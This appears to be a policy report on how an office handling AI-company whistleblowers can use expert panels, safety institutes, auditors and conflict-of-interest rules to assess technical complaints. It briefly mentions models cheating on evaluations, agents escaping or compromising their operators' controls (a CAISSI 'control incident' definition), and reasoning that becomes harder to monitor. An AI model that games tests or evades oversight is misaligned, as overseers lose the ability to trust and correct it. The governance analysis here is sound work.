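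In October 2007 the NESC and the shuttle programme's engineers disagreed about whether Discovery was safe to launch with three of the carbon panels that protected the front edges of its wings from heat. A hole in a similar panel had caused the loss of Columbia. After Discovery's flight in 2005, engineers had used a heat source to look for small defects beneath the panels' protective coating. According to Space.com's *NASA Aims for Oct. 23 Shuttle Launch*, they replaced one badly damaged panel and judged three with tiny cracks safe to fly. The cracks had not changed after two more flights, but nobody knew what had caused them, so managers asked the NESC to investigate.

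The programme's engineers concluded in August 2007 that Discovery could fly as it was. According to Spaceflight Now, the NESC found that the test data did not support the presumed cause of the damage, so engineers could not predict how the damage would develop. If a panel lost its coating, heat might burn through the panel during the return to Earth. The NESC recommended replacing all three panels. That would have delayed the launch until December at the earliest, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA reviewing showstopper for STS-120*.

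NASA had just split its final launch review into two meetings, partly to make it easier for engineers to speak up. At the first meeting, on 10 October, programme engineers recommended launching on time. Two NESC engineers took their dissent to NASA's Chief Engineer, and senior managers considered it at the second meeting six days later. *FRR approve October 23 launch date for STS-120* (Bergin, 2007) reports that the objection lost force when it emerged that the NESC had used heat-inspection data from a different shuttle, Endeavour. The managers approved the launch for 23 October.

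Early inspections in orbit found nothing on Discovery's heat shield that needed a second look, according to Space.com's *Extra Heat Shield Inspection Unlikely for Shuttle Discovery*. This doesn't prove the NESC was wrong. If the risk of a burn-through had been one in 50, which nobody would accept for a crewed flight, Discovery would have returned safely 98% of the time. The NESC's work on the coating led to better inspection methods, according to NASA's *A Look Back*.

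The NESC had no power to stop the launch, but the people who approved it knew that some of NASA's own experts objected and why. A panel for an AI office should aim for at least that. The argument about Endeavour's data also shows why a panel should send its draft to both sides before anyone decides. The NESC could then have explained why data from another shuttle was relevant, or withdrawn that part of its case.

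An AI office would find some of the NESC's methods hard to copy. In NASA's *Looking Back, Moving Forward*, the NESC's director says experts can help in an emergency only if they already do routine work with the programme and know its hardware. An outside office can't easily place people inside a developer's teams, though it could ask developers to brief all the experts on its standing list a few times a year.

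The NESC also mostly examines NASA's own projects, and it had more trouble getting records from outside NASA. Its first assessment concerned the risk of a toxic fuel leak from CALIPSO, a satellite built with the French space agency. In its report, the NESC criticised the French agency for being slow to supply detailed documents, according to SpaceNews. An AI office will depend on another organisation's records in almost every case.

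### When members may recognise the employee

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked together. Jacob Hilton, for example, sits on the EU panel and signed the employees' open letter of 2024. A member with a similar background might recognise the engineer from a project, a favourite phrase or an argument she had already made to colleagues. If each member independently has a 10% chance of recognising her, the chance that at least one does is 27% for a panel of three and 41% for a panel of five.

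The office can reduce the risk in several ways, but each may make the panel's answer less accurate.

| Measure | How it protects the employee | What it costs in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the company, model, dates and exact scores | Members can't match the question to a known project | Members can't recalculate the statistics or notice what is unusual for that company |
| Choose members from outside the company's circle | They are less likely to know the employee or her colleagues | They may not know what is normal at a frontier developer |
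| Write the papers from company records and withhold the employee's letter | Members don't see her wording or how much she knew | Staff may misunderstand her point and ask the wrong question |
| Give each member only part of the papers | No member sees enough to identify her | Nobody may notice that two records contradict each other |

For the engineer's first complaint, the office could tell the panel that a model solved about a fifth of a set of cyberattack tasks under a short time limit and about half with more time. It could ask which result better represents what a patient attacker could achieve, and which further facts would change the answer. Sharing the exact figures would be risky because the company has published the score of 11 out of 50. The panel doesn't need them if the office's own specialist has already ruled out chance as an explanation for the difference.

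Asking members what would change their answer also recovers some of the lost accuracy. If a member says it depends on whether the model's tools worked in the short runs, staff can check the transcripts and report only whether the tools worked. If members keep asking for details that would identify the engineer, the office should consult her before releasing any.

Before sending the papers out, the office could show them to one trusted person who knows the industry and ask that person to guess which company and team they concern. If the guess is correct, staff should rewrite the papers. The engineer should also read the final version if the office can reach her safely. She may notice a revealing detail that staff think harmless, or see that they have misunderstood her complaint.

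### When a release is days away

Panels tend to be slow. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office can take two weeks to consider a panel's request for information and another two to process an alert. The developer also needs time to reply, and the panel to vote. By then, a model that was nearing release when the employee complained may have been public for a month.

A panel can work faster if someone else has already established the facts. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion, weeks after METR reported on it. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, from dpa-AFX, gives totals from the brief that match METR's. The panel could therefore concentrate on what the incident meant.

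When the facts are still uncertain, an office can ask for an opinion in two stages. Suppose the engineer's company plans to release a stronger model in ten days and is relying on the same short test.

| | Provisional opinion | Full opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Five days | Eight weeks |
| Members | Three from the standing list | Five, at least three of them new to the case |
| Question | Is there good reason to doubt that the model is below the threshold? | Is the model more likely than not above the threshold? |
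| Evidence | The records the office already has, and a written reply from the company within 48 hours | Complete transcripts, any repeated tests, and answers from both sides |
| Answer | Yes, no or cannot tell, with each member's main reason | A joint opinion, with any dissents |

The provisional question sets a lower standard because the office only has to decide whether to ask for more time. If two of the three members answer yes, the office could ask the company to postpone the release, or alert a regulator that can order a delay. If the members cannot tell, they should name the one or two records that would help most, which the office can request the same day.

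The provisional opinion should state which evidence the members had not seen, and should expire when the full opinion is published. New members should write down their first views before reading the provisional opinion. People who have signed an opinion may be reluctant to abandon it, so a panel made up of the same members might use the eight-week full review to defend their five-day provisional opinion.

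### Which disputes suit a panel

A panel is most useful when the facts are reasonably clear but experts disagree about what they mean. For example, they might disagree about the lasting effect of nine days of faulty reward. A panel can also help with new science, such as whether a novel training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. No office can employ a specialist in every new method, and a few researchers who have studied this one may know more about it than the office's whole staff. But if the office can answer the question with an affordable test, it should run the test first.

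Panels are poor at reading logs. One security investigator could look up in an hour whether the contractor's account was active, while five professors could spend a day debating it. Dividing 1,300 transcripts among five panelists would also work badly, because each would apply slightly different standards and nobody would see the whole pattern. Staff should do this work and give the panel the results, along with any passages whose meaning is unclear.

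An office also should not wait for a panel when a danger is continuing. If the contractor's account is still open when the engineer's letter arrives, the office should have the company close it that day and keep the access logs. To protect the engineer's identity, the office could ask the company to check every former contractor's account.

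## Referring a case to a safety institute or independent evaluator

An office without the staff or equipment to answer a technical question can refer it to an organisation that has both. For the engineer's complaint about the cyberattack test, it could approach the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart, the EU's AI Office, or an independent evaluator such as METR. Of these, only the AI Office can both receive an employee's report and force a company to cooperate.

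### Making a referral

An office should pass on a whole concern only when the recipient has the power to investigate it and can protect the employee at least as well as the office can. Otherwise it should send a technical question without the accusation. For example, it could ask a testing institute how far a model's score on 50 cyberattack tasks might rise with ten times the budget, and what would make the longer runs invalid. The institute's staff can answer that from experience, without knowing which company is involved. This is better than asking whether the company hid a dangerous result, because judging a company's conduct is not the institute's job.

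Naming the model is sometimes best, because the institute may already have tested it. The office could then ask what the institute found in its own runs under short and long budgets. To hide that somebody has complained about one company, the office can ask about the leading models of three or four companies at once.

The engineer has to agree before anything drawn from her letter leaves the office. She should know who will read it, what dealings the recipient has with her employer, and whether the recipient might later have to release it. AISI, for example, is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law applies to its files, although the law exempts some confidential material. She may approve a question about the test but not one about the contractor's account, so the office should record exactly what she approved. She should also send any further answers through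 the office, because legal protection often depends on who receives a disclosure. What she tells an evaluator directly may not be protected even if her original letter was.

A file can identify the employee who copied it even after her name is removed. A spreadsheet may record its last editor, and some companies make small changes to each copy of a sensitive document to trace leaks. The office should retype the figures the recipient needs and keep the original file.

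The deadline depends on the work. An institute might be able to look up existing results in a week or two, but a new evaluation takes longer. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

Both sides should also agree that the lack of a reply does not mean the concern is unfounded. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticises the federal testing plan OpenAI published in June for letting a developer release a model if the government's testers had not finished in time. An office would make the same mistake if it closed the engineer's complaint because an institute had not replied.

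The office remains responsible for the outcome. Somebody on its staff has to follow up on the referral, ask which checkpoint the recipient tested and what it didn't look at, and consider the answer alongside the other evidence. If AISI replied that increasing the budget tenfold often doubles a score, the 27 would look more believable, but the office would still have to find out whether this particular model had cheated.

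### The possible recipients in December 2026

| Recipient | Staff and money | What it can test | Can it compel access? | Can it receive employees' reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Roughly 100 recruits from intelligence, universities and industry; about $80 million a year | Cyberattacks on simulated networks, persuasion, safeguards | No | It has no formal role in this |
| CAISSI (US, formerly CAISI) | Small staff without a permanent head; $10 million a year | Frontier models and their safeguards, in secure conditions | No | Probably, as a "federal authority" under SB 53 |
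| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, three of whom receive reports | General-purpose models, with outside experts if needed | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, including anonymous ones |
| Independent evaluators | METR has about 35 employees and $71 million in commitments | Long tasks, cheating, incidents | No, they rely on contracts | They can listen, but SB 53 does not list them |

AISI is the best equipped to assess the engineer's first complaint. Its yearly budget is roughly 20 times that of the illustrative six-specialist office, and in October the British government promised it an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Offices outside Britain may also be able to use AISI. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing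 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

An employee should be more careful about writing to AISI herself. British law makes it easiest to claim protection for an outside report if it goes to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons", so she should first check whether AISI is on it. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

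The American centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a much weaker position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that its director was hired and fired within days in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

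CAISSI still does useful technical work. In July its parent institute launched a programme that tests models on data developers cannot access, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such tests would help assess a claim that a model had seen the test questions in training. In October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An office could use this definition to word a question about an escaped agent. But until CAISSI's reporting line is clearer, an office should send it only questions that reveal nothing about a source.

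The EU's AI Office is the natural place to send a whole concern. Since August it has had the power to demand documents from a developer, require access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and impose fines. It can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, though AIWI notes that the Office also welcomes reports through its channel about other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. The Office had not yet shown it could enforce the rules when it opened the channel in 2025, and no published case yet shows how it handles a disputed evaluation.

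Independent evaluators have the most varied skills, but their position is the least secure. AI companies promote their work but "can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations", as the Associated Press puts it. METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how much evaluators can learn when a company agrees to give them access.

### When an institute depends on companies' goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. Changing this would require new legislation. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release.

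An evaluator's access to new models can disappear suddenly. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers.

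The Trump administration then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access. If the engineer's company had planned to release the new model in ten days, AISI could not have helped test it before then.

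An institute in this position has a reason to avoid investigating a company on an employee's word. If AISI wrongly accused a developer of hiding a result, the developer could decline to share its next model. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and the Prime Minister has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. Even honest staff might prefer to leave a complaint about a close partner to someone else.

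However, the September episode is weak evidence that companies punish unwelcome findings, because the request came from the White House rather than from a developer that disliked a report. AISI has also published results that embarrassed developers, including findings on cheating. No public case shows how it would treat an employee's allegation.

The institute may also have tested the model in dispute. Suppose AISI tested the engineer's model on a short budget before release and told the company that the model was below the threshold. If the office referred the case to AISI, it would be asking AISI to check its own work. AISI's records could still be very valuable, since the company did not produce them and can't edit them. The office should ask AISI for its raw results and settings, and have a specialist from elsewhere interpret them. It should also find out whether AISI's agreement with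 the company allows AISI to share this material.

Such institutes still have resources that a small office could never afford to copy. AISI has simulated company networks for models to attack, staff with security clearances, and years of comparable results from earlier models. An office that built one such network itself would have a single measurement and nothing to compare it with. It could more easily borrow Inspect, AISI's free testing software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, so they could repeat the office's tests without rewriting them.

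This is a strong argument for asking AISI technical questions, but it doesn't make AISI a suitable judge of a company's honesty. An office can ask AISI only what the model can do, and decide for itself whether the company misled anyone. The company then has less reason to treat AISI as its accuser.

The Commons committee has recommended that Parliament write a similar separation into law. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security bill*, a summary from the Society for Computers & Law, explains that a new regulator, distinct from AISI, could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence. The committee also lists the lack of a power to compel access as a gap. If the regulator had that power, a company could no longer retaliate by withholding its next model.

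### How the US Office of Special Counsel refers cases without technical staff

An office can also refer a concern to the accused organisation. The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an agency that takes disclosures from federal employees, has done this for decades. It handles reports on subjects ranging from aircraft maintenance to psychiatric care, and it relies mainly on lawyers. It couldn't accept the engineer's letter because she works for a private company, but someone at CAISSI who believed that a finding had been suppressed could report it to the OSC.

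Under federal law, OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure shows wrongdoing, such as a breach of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This standard is higher than the reasonable belief an employee needs to be protected. OSC decides whether the account is credible and detailed enough to justify making the agency investigate, and does not have to establish that the allegation is true.

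If the disclosure passes, OSC sends it to the head of the agency, who must investigate and produce a signed report within 60 days, unless OSC allows more time. The report must describe how the agency investigated, what evidence it found, which rules were broken and what the agency will do in response. The employee then has 15 days to comment. OSC judges whether the findings appear reasonable and sends the report, the employee's comments and its own assessment to the President and the relevant committees of Congress.

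The employee's comments partly make up for OSC's lack of specialists, because she often understands the subject better than anyone else who reads the report. A lawyer might accept a statement from the engineer's company that its short runs had gone smoothly, but the engineer might know that the model's main tool was broken in half of them. An office could let the engineer comment too, but it would have to rewrite her comments so that the company didn't recognise her. It would also need to secure the company's records before referring anything, because the company would learn from the referral that somebody had complained.

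OSC's experience with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, shows the weakness of self-investigation and the value of outside review. In June 2014 the Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, wrote to President Obama that the VA's medical investigators repeatedly confirmed whistleblowers' allegations and then denied that patients had suffered, which she called a "harmless error" defence. At a facility in Brockton, Massachusetts, a veteran with serious mental health problems had waited more than eight years for his first comprehensive psychiatric evaluation. The investigators confirmed the neglect but did not acknowledge that it had affected his care.

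Without being a psychiatrist, Lerner could see that this conclusion was unreasonable, and the VA announced a restructuring of the investigators' office within weeks. The engineer's company makes a similar argument about the nine days of faulty reward. A lawyer could notice that the company had admitted the fault and denied its importance, but would need a specialist to check the comparison behind the denial. OSC's method works best when the flaw is visible in the agency's own reasoning, and is much less likely to catch a false measurement that the complainant hasn't seen.

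There are other reasons for caution. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSC was struggling with a backlog of cases. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, before his term ended. Dellinger gave up his legal challenge after an appeals court allowed the removal to take effect. An agency head has some reason to take OSC seriously because Congress will read the report. A private developer has less reason to do so unless a regulator will read the report or the office is free to publish it.

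### Private auditors and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, routinely check developers' safety and security claims. They argue that transparency alone can't establish trust, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and need an expert to interpret. With private auditors, the public also wouldn't have to rely entirely on governments being skilled and fast enough. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

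They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
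- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

These levels help an office decide how much weight to give an audit that a company cites in its defence. The engineer says her company left out a damaging run. An AAL-1 audit based on the company's own selection of results can't refute her claim, however competent the auditors were. If the auditors had searched the company's job records for other runs, their report would be far better evidence. The office should also check the audit's date and the model version it covered, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

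Some rules already require outside evaluation or make a promise of it binding. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must engage qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless they can show that it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The EU has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Kodama and Chen note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to use their safety frameworks to describe their dealings with third parties, so a company that promised an outside check of its cyber tests and skipped it could be fined. An office investigating the engineer's complaint should ask for any such evaluation and the correspondence about it.

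OpenAI's June plan would go further and have Congress require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan objects that the auditor would test whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Under that plan, the engineer's company could pass its audit by running the test it had promised, even if its report omitted the 27.

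The more familiar objection is that companies choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially when it has few potential clients. If there are only about five frontier developers, as Khan estimates, an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its market.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the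 pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, companies to accept standard terms that stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor, and someone to "urgently" develop other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain from a larger market. This makes the safeguards against leniency more important, though it is no reason to dismiss their argument.

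Khan raises the alternative that the government could do the assessments itself. She argues that, with so few frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Given the present state of CAISSI, it is hard to be confident that the United States would get either advantage. A government assessor that answers informally to the White House doesn't depend on the companies' money but is still subject to political pressure, and $10 million a year would not pay for close supervision of five developers.

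Even before lawmakers choose between these models, an office with a case that needs an outside test can pick the evaluator, write the question and receive the report first. If the company is paying, it should give the office a fixed sum before the work begins, so that the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result.

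## Managing conflicts of interest when experts come from AI companies

Whether an office hires specialists, borrows them or refers its questions elsewhere, many of the best candidates will have worked for a frontier developer, because few other people have seen large training runs firsthand. If the office excludes former employees of these companies, it may be unable to tell whether nine days of training on a faulty reward signal is normal or negligent, and it might accept the company's explanation because nobody on its staff can see what is wrong with it.

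A former employee may favor the company because she owns shares in it, has friends on the team under investigation, or hopes to go back. She may also be biased against it. Any of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could probably assess a complaint about monitoring there better than most outsiders, but OpenAI would object that they bear a grudge. Someone who has moved to a rival may gain if the office embarrasses her old employer. Even a correct finding does less good if the company can persuade people to ignore it because of who wrote it.

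Nobody appears to have measured how former employees of AI companies behave when they judge those companies, but researchers have studied similar conflicts of interest among scientists, lawyers, patent examiners and doctors.

### Evidence from other fields

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined whether these reviewers judge their own research area better or just favour it. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get cited more, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She measured quality by how often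 other scientists later cited the applicants' work, including work published without the grant.

Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a 2013 draft covering almost 100,000 funding applications, found that each additional permanent member of a review committee who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, whatever the application's quality. But close reviewers were better at recognising the strongest applications, and removing their influence would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%. The published article concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

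The small advantage found at the NIH doesn't show that an AI office should hire former AI company employees. The NIH reviewers favoured a field they liked, which is a milder conflict than owning shares in the company under investigation. However, excluding conflicted experts could harm an AI office more than the NIH, which can replace an excluded reviewer with another competent biologist. An office that excludes everyone who has trained a frontier model may have no adequate replacement.

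Li's draft includes a model of when biased advice is still useful. Suppose a committee wants to fund applications whose expected quality is above *U*, and a reviewer gets a personal benefit *B* when his field receives money. He will recommend any application in that field whose quality he expects to exceed *U* − *B*. If *U* is 60 on an invented 100-point scale and *B* is 5, his recommendation means he expects a quality above 55, which is still informative. If *B* is 50, he will recommend almost anything. The committee knows this and ignores him, so his expertise is wasted. Similarly, an office can allow for a small bias it knows about, but it can't learn much from an expert whose savings depend on the answer.

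Experts sometimes judge work like their own more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had medical researchers score anonymized proposals, and the researchers gave lower scores to those closer to their own expertise. An alumna could likewise be harsher than an outsider, because she knows how a careful team would have handled the faulty reward. The office shouldn't assume it knows whether her background will make her more lenient or harsher.

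An expert's hopes of a future job may matter as much as loyalty to a former employer. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether SEC lawyers who want private jobs go easy on the firms that could hire them or fight hard to show those firms their skill. The study followed 336 lawyers who worked on civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which reported on an early version, said that lawyers who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be tougher. They were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant. However, the published study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

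Critics doubt that this shows the revolving door between the SEC and private firms to be harmless. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) told The New York Times that the study covered only lawyers involved in litigation, while his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

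Smallberg's objection is particularly relevant to an AI office, because a screener who wants to please a company can close a concern and no litigation will reveal it. The incentives may also differ, since a law firm has good reason to hire a lawyer who has beaten its clients in court, while a developer hiring someone to train models gains little from her skill at exposing developers.

Patent examiners may be a closer comparison, since they decide many cases with little publicity. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares examiners' decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office with the jobs they took later. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that eventually hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. It was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. These patents also received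 fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications. An office can therefore expect some risk even from a specialist who only hopes for a job offer.

The type of financial tie also matters. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had 49% higher odds of voting for it than members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, the chance would be about 60% for the first group and 83% for the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

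This could mean that an expert who has advised several developers is a safer choice than one who has worked for a single company. But companies may choose advisers who already like their products, in which case the payments didn't cause the votes. The same uncertainty would apply to former employees of AI companies. Someone who spent six years at a developer may have stayed because she trusts its managers, and selling her shares won't change that trust.

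### When a biased expert is better than a neutral generalist

An office may have to choose between a neutral person who makes many mistakes and an expert who makes fewer but favours the company. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 concerns are well founded. A neutral generalist judges 65% of all the concerns correctly. A former employee of the company rarely upholds a baseless concern, but he recognises only half of the well-founded ones because he tends to believe his old colleagues.

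| Who decides | Founded concerns missed | Baseless concerns upheld | Share of upheld concerns that are founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral generalist | 7 | 28 | 13 of 41 (32%) |
| Alumnus who leans towards the company | 10 | 4 | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The generalist misses three fewer well-founded concerns but upholds 24 more baseless ones. He is therefore the better choice only if missing a well-founded concern does more than eight times as much harm as upholding a baseless one.

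For some concerns, a wrong dismissal plainly does at least eight times as much harm as a false alarm. If the office wrongly dismisses a warning that outsiders can still copy a model's weights, thieves may take them, whereas a false alarm takes the company a few days to check. For a complaint about a missing caveat in a report, a ratio of eight to one seems much too high. An office could reasonably rely on different people for these two cases.

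The ratio also depends on the share of concerns that are well founded, *p*. The generalist is better when missing a well-founded concern does more than 2(1 − *p*)/*p* times as much harm as upholding an unfounded one. This threshold is 18 when one concern in ten is well founded and 3 when four in ten are.

These calculations weight every mistake equally, which favors the generalist. Two-thirds of his findings against companies would be wrong. After a few of these became public, people would stop believing the office, which would hurt engineers with sound complaints.

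The alumnus's answers are also easier to use than they look from the totals. When he upholds a concern about his old company, he goes against his own leaning, and he is right 71% of the time. When either man dismisses a concern, there is about a 12% chance that it was founded. The office could accept most of the alumnus's findings against the company and have someone else review the concerns he dismisses. He dismisses 86, however, so the office would still need a way to choose which ones to reread.

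### Disclosure and the sale of shares

The usual first safeguard is disclosure. Before a specialist sees a case, she should tell the office about shares and options, job offers, relatives and close friends at the company, the terms on which she left, and anything she has said publicly about the dispute. The office should see her departure agreement if it can. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back shares departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but an expert under a similar agreement could lose a great deal of money by upholding a complaint.

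Disclosure should also cover indirect ties. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior White House adviser hired staff who later supported policies that Anthropic favoured. The adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. A common funder is much weaker evidence of bias than owning shares in the company, since people can support a policy because they think it is right. But a company that discovers the connection after an unfavourable finding will object to it more strongly than if the office had disclosed it at the start.

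Disclosing a bias doesn't remove it and may make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An office should therefore use disclosures to decide who works on a case, rather than just printing them at the end of a report.

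A specialist with a financial conflict can sell her shares. A former Google DeepMind researcher, for example, can sell Alphabet stock on any trading day. Shares in an unlisted company are much harder to sell because the company can restrict transfers. It may hold occasional organised sales, known as tender offers, and decide who may take part. A specialist waiting for the next tender offer has good reason not to antagonise the company, and until then nobody knows exactly what her shares are worth.

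Putting a specialist's shares in a blind trust, which an independent manager runs without telling the owner what it holds, doesn't remove the conflict of interest. She knows what went into the trust and that the manager can't easily sell it. The office could keep her off cases that affect the company until she no longer owns the shares, or require her to give them up. Many candidates would refuse, particularly if the shares are worth more than several years' salary at the office.

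Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. An office that hired someone in his position would have no shares to worry about, but the company could still object that he had resigned in protest and made up his mind about its safety. Strong opinions are a poor reason to exclude experts from all work, since most experts have them, but a better reason to exclude them from assessing a complaint they have already publicly said is true.

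A specialist who owns shares in one developer also has an interest in cases about its rivals. If the office finds that the engineer's company misreported a test, customers may move to a competitor whose shares the specialist owns. The office should therefore ask which companies could gain from a finding as well as which could lose.

### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal means standing aside from a case because of a personal or financial interest in it. A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which someone may not work on cases involving a former employer, or work for a company they oversaw. The table gives the main rules for government staff in the United States and Britain.

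| Situation | US federal employees | UK civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| She owns shares in a company that a case affects | Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to take part, unless an exemption or waiver applies. One exemption covers up to $15,000 of listed shares, but not unlisted ones | The Civil Service Management Code requires her to declare holdings that her job could let her benefit, and to follow instructions on keeping or selling them |
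| The case involves her former employer | For one year she should stand aside if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part (section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations) | Her department decides how to manage the conflict |
| She wants to join a company she dealt with | Section 208 also bars her from cases that affect a company with which she is negotiating a job. After she leaves, section 207 permanently bars her from representing anyone to the government on a specific case she worked on. Senior staff also may not lobby their old agency for a year | Under the Business Appointment Rules she may need approval for up to a year after leaving, or two if she was very senior. Approval can come with conditions or a waiting period |

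Under US law, an agency can let a member of a federal advisory committee take part despite a financial interest if it certifies in writing that its need for her services outweighs the conflict. An AI office faces the same dilemma and could copy this rule, provided that it first looks for someone without the conflict and explains each exception.

These rules don't automatically cover an office outside government, which would have to write its own rules into its contracts. A state office would also need to check state law.

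Recusal works well when plenty of people can take over. If the office's only training specialist stands aside, the engineer's complaint may go to somebody who can't assess it. The office should therefore have a second specialist available, perhaps from its standing list for panels. It should also block the recused person's access to the files, since she could otherwise influence the case through a casual remark to a colleague.

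Recusal can rule out a large share of a specialist's work when there are so few frontier developers. A specialist who has worked for two of about five might have to avoid 40% of the office's cases, and more if she also avoids cases that would help or harm those two companies. It makes sense to set different limits for different conflicts. She should never judge a decision she took part in, or the work of a close friend. For other matters involving a former employer, a wait of one or two years is reasonable. She can judge unconnected companies from her first day if she has already dealt with any shares she holds.

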